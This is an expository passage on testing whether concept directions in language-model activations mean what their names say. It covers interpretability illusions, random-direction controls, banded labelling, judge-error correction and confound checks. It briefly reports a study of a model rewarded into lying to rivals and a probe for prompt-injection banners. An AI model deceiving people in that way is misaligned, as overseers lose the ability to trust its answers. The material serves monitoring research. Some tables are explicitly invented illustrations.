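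The rule for choosing which tokens to mark can also make a text fail. It picks the five tokens whose cosines are largest in absolute value, but some directions have a negative cosine with nearly all text because of a component that all activations share. Suppose a text's cosines run from −0.30 to 0.10, and 0.10 is exceptionally high for that direction. The text ranks near the top, but its five marked tokens may all have negative cosines. They then represent the opposite pole, and the text cannot pass. Subtracting the direction's average cosine before choosing the tokens would fix this.

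### How much a verified passage is worth

One verified text among 128 candidates is a weak bar. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated texts, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 is

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92

so almost any direction would pass. Sixty-four is a much better result. The two poles of a pair have 256 candidates in each corpus, of which such a judge would wrongly accept about five.

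The 2% is an illustration, and the true rate must differ a lot between concepts. Most chatbot replies are formal, so a judge would probably find clearly formal wording in most random replies. A high count for formality is then weak evidence about the direction. Readers need to compare the count with the number of texts that pass when they are selected by a random direction or by chance. Scherbakov and colleagues used random directions as a control in one steering experiment but report no such control for the corpus search.

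Their judge was also not blind. It received the names of both poles, a description of the contrast, and the information that a concept detector had fired on the marked spans. Each text had up to five marked spans and one success was enough to pass, so a lenient judge would have many chances to agree. Swapping the signs of the marks in a small share of the texts would have measured how readily the judge accepts a wrong label.

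Neither study's top passages give an error rate for the direction in use, which requires sampling below the top as well.

### Neuron 221

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), the classic warning about top passages, predates all of this work. It studied BERT, a model Google introduced in 2018 that turns text into vectors but does not hold conversations. The paper represented each sentence by the final-layer activation at the marker that opens it, a vector of 768 numbers, and called each position in the vector a neuron. Scoring sentences by one neuron is the same as taking the dot product of each sentence's vector with a direction that has a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else.

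"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" scored 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret in one corpus, but not when the corpus changed.

| Corpus | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Events introduced by an exact date |
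| Online novels | A character takes something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

Anyone who had used only the Quora questions would have called it a neuron for songs and had no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. Two people judged each set.

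| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions did as well as neurons. Their patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 5.1 for the sets of random sentences in which people saw a pattern. The samples are small, but the gap between random directions and random sentences is much too large to be luck. Approximate 95% intervals for how often people saw a pattern are 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. The meaning people saw in a neuron also changed between corpora, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four.

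Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a set had a pattern, and when each annotator is counted separately, they saw one in a third of the random sets. A researcher who reads a list alone, already hoping to find something, could easily see patterns in random sets more often than that.

### Why random directions have coherent top passages

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, different corpora occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one region may not resemble those furthest along it in another. A simple linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from.

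Suppose a model represents each sentence as two numbers, so that a sentence's score along the direction (1, 1) is their sum. On Quora, questions about songs lie near (4, 3) and questions about algebra near (5, 0). In novels, scenes with a briefcase lie near (−1, 7) and quarrels near (0, 4). Songs then score highest on Quora, with 7 against 5, and briefcases score highest in the novels, with 6 against 4, although the direction represents neither songs nor briefcases.

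The top scores were often not comparable across corpora. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the corpora two at a time, the ranges of the top ten scores overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the ten top-scoring sentences from one corpus all scored below the top ten from the other.

The second cause explains why there is any pattern at all. Sentences with similar content have similar activations, so the top ten sentences, which lie at the edge of a region, are often neighbors that share a topic or form. To test this, the paper compared the distances among the top ten with the distances from each of them to its nearest neighbors. These distances overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern than where they had not (0.026 against 0.010 on the paper's measure). The difference was clear overall but not statistically significant in two of the four corpora, so the conclusion that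 the patterns come primarily from neighboring sentences seems a little strong.

Unusual sentences add to the problem. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the illusion remained even after they removed the most distant 10%. It is still worth checking whether a passage that seems to illustrate a concept also comes top for unrelated directions.

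The third cause is the annotators. One of the six recorded 0.56 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6, so some of these patterns must have depended on who was reading.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The names that researchers give to directions usually imply more than one corpus can establish. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

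- A global concept becomes more common as one moves along a direction, wherever one starts.
- A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster of similar sentences, but there is no direction along which it becomes steadily more common.

A monitor that runs on all kinds of traffic needs a direction for a global concept. The top ten sentences can look the same in all three cases, so Bolukbasi and colleagues used a test that covers the whole range of scores. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's score, cut it into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the counts rise or fall steadily across all five groups, the word's frequency tracks the neuron's score. Five counts in random order would do this 1.7% of the time (2/5!).

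The test covered every combination of a neuron and one of 915 common words. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the combinations were steady, far more than chance would produce. Only about 1.6% were steady in the same direction in all four corpora, or roughly one in 17 of those that were steady in a single corpus.

That small remainder is still good evidence that global directions exist. If the four corpora were unrelated, the single-corpus rates would predict agreement in about 0.06% of cases, and the observed rate was about 25 times higher. The words that most often tracked a neuron's activation were common ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which suggests the pattern reflects grammar and style more than subject matter. Word counts are a crude measure of concepts, but the same test works with human or model ratings of, for example, how fearful a passage is.

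The top passages can also fail to reveal what a real global direction encodes. Most sentences involve several concepts, and the top ten may share one that the direction does not encode. If a direction mixes ten concepts, the top ten may contain one example of each and look like noise. Such a list is evidence against a single-concept label, but it doesn't show that the direction is meaningless.

### Several corpora, random directions and blind judges

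Each of these causes suggests a safeguard. Using several different corpora exposes patterns that appear in only one of them. Comparing the results with those for random directions shows how much of the coherence comes from the similarity of neighboring passages. Blind judging limits how much the reader's expectations can affect the interpretation.

Researchers who test a concept direction have an advantage over those who interpret neurons, because they name the concept before they look at the passages. The BERT annotators could report any pattern. The top passages of a random direction will usually share some pattern, but it will seldom be fear. Researchers lose this advantage if the judge knows which concept to look for and stretches the label, for example by counting a tense football match as fear. It is therefore useful to compare the number of fearful passages at the top of the fear direction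 with the number at the top of random directions.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models decline to answer, made a random direction by drawing each entry from a standard normal distribution and scaling the vector to length 1. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between such a vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d. Llama-3.1-8B activations have 4,096 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.016, so the random direction is nearly perpendicular to the concept direction. The study measured a cosine of about 0.02 in a smaller Qwen model.

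One random direction is not enough for comparison, since it might do unusually well or badly by chance. A concept direction that was no better than random would have a one-in-20 chance of coming first against 19 random directions, and a one-in-100 chance against 99.

A stricter control is to shuffle the labels on the texts used to build the direction and recompute the difference of means. The resulting direction reflects the same writers, topics and styles as the real one, but not the concept, so it is more likely than a random vector to point along the ways in which those texts vary.

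Blind judging can take two forms. In one, the judge reads a list of passages and describes what they share without being told any label. This prevents a label from influencing the description, but the judge may be misled by apparent patterns, as the BERT annotators were. In the other, the judge gets a definition of fear and rates single passages in random order, without knowing whether each came from the fear direction, a random direction or a random draw. The ratings can be compared numerically, while the descriptions can reveal that a direction's name is wrong in a way nobody had considered. It makes sense to collect the descriptions first, before the judge sees the definition.

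Suppose a judge rates three kinds of passages in each of three corpora: the top 20 for a fear direction, the top 20 for each of 19 random directions, and 20 drawn at random. A model can easily produce these 1,260 ratings, and people can check a sample. The invented results below show the number of fearful passages out of 20.

| Source of the passages | Web pages | Chat logs | Old newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
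| Fear direction | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Random directions: average | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random directions: highest of 19 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Random draw | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The name "fear" still fits the direction on web pages and in chat logs. In old newspapers, the direction does worse than the best random direction, so its scores there are unreliable. The next step would be to read the 16 newspaper passages without fear and see whether they share something else, such as reports of storms. Each corpus has to be ranked separately, because in a pooled ranking one corpus could take nearly all the top places and hide the failure.

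### Whether current models show the same illusion

Later work has tested parts of the problem, but nobody seems to have repeated the full 2021 BERT experiment, with several corpora, random directions and blind annotators, on a current chat model. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that top examples can support confident descriptions of random directions, and still rely on the 2021 result as evidence.

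The nearest modern counterpart to the random control is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). It trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to about seven billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with randomized weights. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions from a model's activations without labels. One language model wrote a description of each direction from example texts, and another used the description to pick out where the direction was active. Scores on this test were similar for normal and randomized models, and well above a control that stayed near chance. A model with randomized weights can't have learned much about the world, so a description that passes this test may reflect regularities in the text rather than a concept the model has learned.

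Other measures of meaning have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a technique for reading semantic properties from a model's internal features got high scores even on random or corrupted features.

Work on neurons suggests that high-scoring texts also mix several patterns in models newer than BERT. *NeuronScope* (2026) separated the high-scoring texts of neurons in three open models into distinct patterns, and its descriptions predicted the neurons' activity better than those from methods that give one description in a single pass. It did not test whether the patterns change from one corpus to another.

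*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) came closer to addressing that question. It studied neurons that promote one particular next word and found that their top prompts came from at least two parts of The Pile. That is reassuring for these neurons, but their function is unusually narrow, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

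The search by Scherbakov and colleagues is the best available evidence on concept directions. In every combination of model and corpus, at least 1,000 of their 1,036 pairs had a verified text at both poles. Neuron 221 would have failed such a test, because nothing about songs appeared among the top sentences quoted from Wikipedia or the novels. The result is suggestive at most, because the comparison changed the model and its vectors along with the corpus, and the verification was lenient.

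There is no obvious reason for the illusion to have disappeared in newer models, since corpora still differ and similar texts still have similar activations. Concept directions are probably less prone to it than BERT's neurons were, because their names do not come from the top passages. How much less is unknown, but including a few random directions in each corpus search would measure it. Random directions have already been a useful control in steering experiments. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a model's personas, compared learned directions with random ones that had passed an initial filter. Between 74% and 79% of the learned directions had consistent effects on at least four groups of prompts, compared with 15% to 31% of the random ones.

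Even a large corpus may have no strong example of what a direction encodes. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) points out that the highest-scoring passages may activate a direction only weakly, or may be about something else. It proposes training a copy of the language model to take a direction as input and write texts whose activations point along it. The scores of these texts could be compared with those from a corpus search. If the generated texts have a cosine of 0.6 with the direction and the best natural passage only 0.2, the corpus probably lacks what the direction stands for. Natural text is still needed, because generated texts don't show what scores high in real traffic.

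Reading only the highest-scoring passages can also give too narrow a picture of a direction, whatever the corpus. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that descriptions based only on top examples tend to be concise and specific, and to fit those examples well, but often fail to cover the other texts on which a direction is active. Descriptions based on a broader random sample covered more of these texts but sometimes fit the top examples less well. This matters a great deal for a monitor, because most of the passages it flags will score well below the top fifty.

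## Estimating how often the direction is right and what it misses

The top-scoring passages show a direction's precision only at extreme scores, and they leave out passages that express the concept but score low. Estimating precision at a lower threshold, or recall at any threshold, requires labeling passages from the whole range of scores. Plain random sampling is inefficient for this when the concept is rare. If one passage in 100 expresses the concept, a random sample of 300 will include about three that do.

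### Labeling a sample from every band

It takes less work to sort the passages by score, cut the ranking into bands, and label a random sample from each band. Multiplying the share of true cases in each sample by the size of its band gives an estimate of how many true cases the band contains. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for online platforms that have to estimate how many rule-breaking comments their moderation misses.

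Suppose a fear direction has scored 1,000,000 passages, and people label 100 from each of three bands.

| Band | Passages | True cases among 100 labeled | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 30 | 2,700 |
| Bottom | 990,000 | 1 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 13,500 |

If the threshold includes only the top band, precision is 90%, but recall is 900 out of 13,500, or about 7%. Lowering the threshold to include the middle band raises recall to 27% and cuts precision to 36%. The weights are essential because, without them, the 300 pooled labels would show 90 of 121 true cases in the top band, a recall of 74% instead of 7%.

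The estimate is valid even when the direction is poor. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which applies the same estimator to models' reported confidence, points out that a badly calibrated score does not invalidate the estimate, because the score is only used to sort items into bands. A poor direction makes the bands more alike, so the estimate needs more labels.

However, the sampling within each band must be random. If a researcher instead picks passages that look interesting, the 300 labels show only that the corpus contains at least 121 passages with fear and at least 179 without. The researcher can't infer anything from them about the other 999,700 passages.

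### The one hit in the bottom band

Nearly three-quarters of the estimated true cases come from a single labeled passage. One true case in 100 labeled passages gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025% to 5.4% for the true rate, or between 250 and 54,000 true cases in a band of 990,000 passages. Even if the estimates for the upper bands are exactly right, recall at the top threshold could be anywhere from 2% (900/57,500) to 23% (900/3,850).

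Equal samples are therefore a bad use of 300 labels. To estimate the total number of true cases as precisely as possible, the labels for each band should be proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the band and p its share of true cases. In this example the bottom band should get 287 of the 300 labels, the middle band 12 and the top band one. The moderation paper advises spending few labels on bands where violations are very rare or very common, which is sensible for bands of similar size but not when the low band is 110 times as large as the next. In practice, each band needs a reasonable minimum, since the top band's precision is also of interest. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) compared several methods of oversampling informative items when true cases are rare, and found that they saved more labels in estimating F1 than in estimating accuracy.

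Keyword search can find some of the missed cases. Suppose a search of the bottom band for words like "afraid" and "terrified" returns 20,000 passages, and 40 of 100 sampled at random are true cases. That gives an estimate of 8,000 true cases, with a range of about 6,100 to 10,100. Suppose the remaining 970,000 passages are treated as a new band, and a random sample of 100 contains no true cases. Recall is then at most 9%, because the search results include thousands of true cases that scored low. It could be as low as 2%, because zero true cases in 100 is compatible with a rate of 3.6%, which would mean 35,000 more cases.

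Raising the lower end requires checking far more of the remainder, and a model judge can do most of the reading. Suppose it reads 20,000 randomly chosen passages from the remainder and flags 640, of which people confirm four. Scaling up gives between about 50 and 500 cases in the remainder, which puts recall at the top threshold between 6% and 9%. The range would hardly change if the judge had missed half the cases. It would be too narrow if the judge had missed nearly all of them, for example because it doesn't detect implied fear, so people should also check some of the passages it didn't flag.

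Keyword search alone is a poor way to find what a direction misses, because it finds the explicit cases that the direction is also most likely to find. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search. A search with either method must therefore miss some cases that a model's activations could reveal.

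### Correcting for the judge's errors

Using a judge's labels without human confirmation is cheaper, but its errors then bias the count. If a judge has recall r and false-positive rate f, and the concept is truly present in a share θ of the passages, the share that the judge flags is

p = θr + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and has long been used for medical screening tests:

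θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating r and f on a small calibration set that people have labeled, and reporting an interval that includes the uncertainty of those estimates. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of passages the judge has read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration passages without and with the concept.

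*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction for a judge that decided whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On the calibration set, the judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs (r = 87.1%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 other pairs (f = 3.2%). The table applies these error rates, which are good, to the two lower bands of the fear example, assuming the judge reads both bands in full. The last column shows what the same 164 human labels would achieve without a judge.

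| Band | True share | Share the judge flags | Corrected estimate | 164 random human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 30% | 28.4% | 30% ± 4 points | 30% ± 7 points |
| Bottom | 1% | 4.0% | 1% ± 4 points | 1% ± about 1.5 points |

The judge nearly halves the margin of error in the middle band but widens it in the bottom band. The uncorrected count there would be 40,000 cases, four times the true number, and the correction has to subtract a false-positive rate of 3.2% estimated from only three errors. For rare concepts, having people check the judge's flags, as in the search above, works better. If the correction is used anyway, most of the calibration labels should go to passages without the concept, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from f. Lee and colleagues propose a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to find the best split.

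The correction also assumes that r and f are the same in the calibration set as in the passages it is applied to, which is doubtful across score bands. True cases tend to be blatant in the top band and are probably subtle in the bottom band, so a judge calibrated on the top band will miss a larger share of the cases in the bottom band than its measured recall suggests. The peer-review study had a similar gap because its calibration set contained no pairs of comments written by two humans. The study describes the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

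In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to benchmark questions and measured each judge's quality by r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using a single calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The estimate divides any calibration mismatch by r − f, so a mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is weak. Comparing a direction's precision on web pages and in chat logs carries the same risk, so each corpus needs its own calibration labels.

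A more forgiving method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human share in the sample + b × (judge's share in the whole band − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose people find fear in 30 of 100 passages from the middle band, while the judge flags 26 of those 100 and 28.4% of the whole band. The sample evidently contained slightly too few fearful passages. The estimate stays at 30% with b = 0 and rises to 32.4% with b = 1. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes this family of estimators for banded samples, including the option of fitting b to how closely the judge follows the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, a method of this type stayed reliable at levels of judge quality where the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration did not.

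Researchers can also assign fewer human labels to groups of examples where the judge is reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most labeling when the judge's reliability differs greatly between groups and the reliable group is large. All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. For a concept like deception, two people should label at least part of the sample, because no correction can make the estimate more exact than their agreement about what counts.

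### Whether only the highest token scores carry the signal

Low recall can result from the direction itself or from the way its token scores are combined. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, argue that only the very highest token scores reliably indicate a concept. They compared tokens inside labeled spans, such as a sarcastic sentence, with tokens from texts without the concept, and found that the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. Even at the best layers, most tokens inside the spans scored below the 99th percentile of the comparison tokens. The overlap was worst for text.

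Their detector sets the threshold so that a share δ of the in-concept tokens in a validation set score above it. It flags a text if any of its tokens scores above the threshold. They chose δ and the layer separately for each concept to maximize F1. The best δ was usually between 2% and 10%, but it was 40% for one of the sarcasm datasets.

A threshold can detect most texts that express a concept even if only one in ten of their tokens passes it. If a fearful sentence has 20 tokens and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 88% of such sentences (1 − 0.9²⁰). Tokens in a sentence are not independent, so the real figure is lower. False positives add up in the same way, so the threshold has to be high. If one ordinary token in 1,000 passes, 18% of 200-token passages without the concept will be flagged.

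Goldberg and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and three text datasets. GPT-4o wrote the 1,446 paragraphs of the Sarcasm dataset, and about half of them contain one sarcastic sentence. For the other two text datasets, it added neutral context to sarcastic tweets (iSarcasm, 1,734 texts) and to emotional Reddit comments (GoEmotions, 5,427 texts). The table gives F1 scores for directions from linear classifiers on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct.

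| Method | Sarcasm | iSarcasm | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every text | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the token scores | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Last token's score | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Averaged activation, with a direction trained on averages | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| High-tail threshold | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On the Sarcasm paragraphs, the mean token score did no better than flagging everything. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the high-tail threshold reached 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative.

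These results are good evidence against averaging token scores when a concept takes up one sentence of a longer text, but they don't establish the broader claim that only the tail is reliable. The text datasets put each concept in a short span surrounded by neutral filler, so a mean is bound to do badly on them. A concept that is spread through a whole text, like formality, might give a different result.

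The two averaging methods in the table also differ less than they seem to. The mean of the dot products is the same number as the dot product with the mean activation,

(h₁·v + … + hₙ·v) / n = ((h₁ + … + hₙ) / n) · v

so, leaving aside normalization and the choice of layer, the methods differ only in the direction v. One learned its direction from single tokens and the other from averages. That change alone raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.91 on iSarcasm, so much of the mean's poor showing there came from reading averages with a direction built for tokens.

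Goldberg and colleagues also tested directions that were the mean of the positive activations after centering, which are closely related to difference-in-means. With these directions on iSarcasm, the averaged activation beat the high-tail threshold in all three language models, by 0.05 in Llama, 0.06 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. Their main comparison omits the most obvious baseline, a text's maximum score with a threshold fitted to whole texts in the usual way.

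A simplified version of the method did nearly as well as the full one and is practical for a corpus without labeled spans. It keeps the top 2% of each text's tokens, about two per text in these datasets, and fits one threshold using only labels for whole texts. For a banded sample, it is best to rank the same passages by a mean and by a high-tail score, then put the passages where the rankings disagree most in a separate band and label them. If the passages ranked highly only by the tail score are mostly true cases, the mean has been ranking true cases too low.

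### Scoring a written label

So far, the concept has been the truth and the direction has tried to detect it. Researchers who write descriptions for neurons or other directions usually run the test the other way round. They give a judge the label and some passages, and ask it to predict which ones activate the direction. If the judge predicts well, the label is supposedly good. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the main versions:

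- In simulation, a model predicts the activation of every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In the study that introduced the method, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more.
- In detection, the judge only has to say whether the direction is active somewhere in a passage. This is cheaper, and it is the natural choice for testing a name like "fear".

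Detection can give a vague label a high score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures and a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron is active on the pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label (precision) | Pictures fitting the label that are active (recall) | F1 |
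|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

Checking only the active pictures makes "animal" look as good a label as "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first of these measures recall, because they treat the activation as what is to be predicted.) Reading top passages has the same problem. If every top passage for a "fear" direction is frightening, "strong emotion" would fit them just as well.

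Oikarinen and colleagues tested which of 18 measures detect such errors. They took correct labels and either removed half of the positives at random or added as many false ones. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases. Only correlation, cosine, F1, the closely related overlap measure IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. The share of active inputs that fit the label never fell when they added false positives.

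AUROC also failed, because most concepts are rare. Suppose a direction is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and a label fits those 100 plus 100 others. Predicting activity from the label gives an AUROC of 0.995, almost the 1.000 of a perfect label, because the 100 errors are only about 1% of the 9,900 inactive passages. F1 drops to 0.67. Correlation also failed when half the test passages came from the top of the ranking and half were random, which is a common way to reduce labeling. Such a sample seldom includes the near misses that would show that a label is too broad.

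Giving the judge another direction's label shows whether the judge relies on the label at all. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), detection scores of 0.80 to 0.89 fell to about 0.50 when the descriptions were shuffled. But a shuffled label is usually about something unrelated, so this control can't show whether the original label is too vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that, by design, detection can't distinguish a label that fits one direction from a label that fits a whole group of similar ones, and that selecting labels by this score favors generic ones. A second control, useful for a fear direction, is to score the label "fear" on directions for anger, sadness and surprise, as well as on random directions. If "fear" predicts the anger direction's activity nearly as well as the fear direction's, the label is too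 broad or the two directions are hard to tell apart.

Better negatives also help. For AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues wrote hard negatives that use ambiguous words in a sense the concept does not cover. For a fear direction, suitable negatives would be angry or sad passages, and sentences like "I'm afraid we're closed". Another helpful test is to ask a model to write new passages from the label and check whether they activate the direction. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that this test penalizes labels that are too broad, whereas detection penalizes those that are too narrow.

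Scores from different studies are comparable only if the procedures match, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the labeling and scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in the scores. One such choice is which examples to give the model that writes the labels. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) compared labels written from the most extreme examples with labels written from random examples above a moderate threshold. On satellite images, labels from the extreme examples had an F1 of 65.0%, compared with 71.2% for the best moderate threshold. The gap on tissue slides was similar. One direction for pale staining was probably most active on empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. The passages already labeled in the middle bands can serve as more typical examples.

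## Finding out whether the direction tracks something else

Labeling a sample shows how often a direction is wrong, but not why. A "fear" direction with many false positives might respond to anger, violence or an urgent style, and each would cause different errors in other text. Even a direction with few errors may track something that accompanies fear in the labeled passages, rather than fear itself. Researchers can test for each possibility with pairs of texts that share the suspected confound but differ in the concept.

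### Why held-out tests miss confounds

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a confound that is present in both the training data and the test data. Suppose 95% of the fearful stories used to find a direction take place at night and 95% of the neutral ones take place by day. A direction that tracks only darkness will classify 95% of the held-back stories correctly, and testing on more stories of the same kind won't change that. In a test set where half of each group takes place at night, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

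Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the confound is perfect. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit on conversations with allies. There the true bit always equals the answer the model should give, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer have identical training labels and come out as the same probe. With rivals the two labels are opposites, which means that

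AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A version of Gemma-2-9B had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. In its conversations with rivals, the truth was still readable from the last layer's activations, where a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000. The prompt had stated the bit, so this probe may have read a retained copy. The ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, which could wrongly suggest that the model had hidden the truth or lost track of it. More ally conversations would not have exposed the problem. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally conversations, but their AUROCs for the truth with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

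### From false positives to matched pairs

False positives in natural text are a good source of rival explanations, because they show what the direction responds to outside its building set. Sorting them by what they share gives a list of suspects. These are only hypotheses, since people also saw patterns in the top sentences of random directions in BERT. For each suspect, the researcher writes matched negatives, which keep the suspected confound but lack the concept. For a fear direction, the list might look like this:

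| False positives | Possible confound | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Furious product reviews | Any strong negative emotion | One incident, told by a frightened person and by an angry one |
| Plot summaries of thrillers | Violence | One violent scene, with a frightened witness and with a bored one |
| "I'm afraid we're closed" | Vocabulary | "I'm afraid of the dog" and "I'm afraid the dog is out" |
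| Short messages in capitals | Urgent style | Two such messages, about a burglar and about a sale |

Each pair goes through the model with the same direction, layer and readout as the corpus search. It also helps to test the reverse case, texts that have the concept but not the confound, such as a calmly worded letter from a frightened person. If these texts score low, the direction depends at least partly on the confound.

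The first features to test are those the model represents strongly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied ways of getting correct answers from a model without labels for the task itself. On comments rated by a fact-checking site, nearly all the methods matched political leaning better than accuracy, even with a question about accuracy in the prompt. In math problems, adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods. Labels keep a direction from tracking the stronger feature only if that feature and the concept don't coincide in the labeled texts.

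An easy early check is to fit a baseline that doesn't use the model's activations, like the word-count classifiers in AXBENCH. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits one to properties of the prompt, such as its length, topic, keywords and any year it mentions. The paper's example of a confound is a benchmark that mixes easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events. "The model is correct" and "the event is early" are then nearly the same label. Adding obscure questions about early events, which the model gets wrong, separates the two labels.

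### Comparing scores within pairs

The simplest result to report is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept scores higher. This cancels whatever the two texts have in common. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the score, differences in context shift it with a standard deviation of 2, and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, then

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(1 / √(2 × 0.5²)) = 0.92

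AUROC over all texts = Φ(1 / √(2 × (2² + 0.5²))) = 0.63

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The direction responds to the concept, but no single threshold would detect it well, because the context affects the score more. A monitor usually has one threshold for all conversations, so both numbers are worth reporting.

A study of prompt injection shows the difference on real data. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on screenshots with and without a malicious banner, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.998. They then changed only the banner's content, keeping its place, size and color.

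| Content of the harmless banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of malicious against harmless banner | Pairs in which the malicious banner scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 | 11 of 20 |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 18 of 20 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 | 20 of 20 |

The probe detected scrambled letters as readily as an attack, so its near-perfect score came mostly from responding to text on a banner. The result for ordinary instructions is less clear, because the malicious banner usually scored higher than the ordinary one it was paired with. Twenty pairs are also too few to show that two kinds of text score the same. With 11 of 20, the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

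### Prompt-injection probes and clean twins

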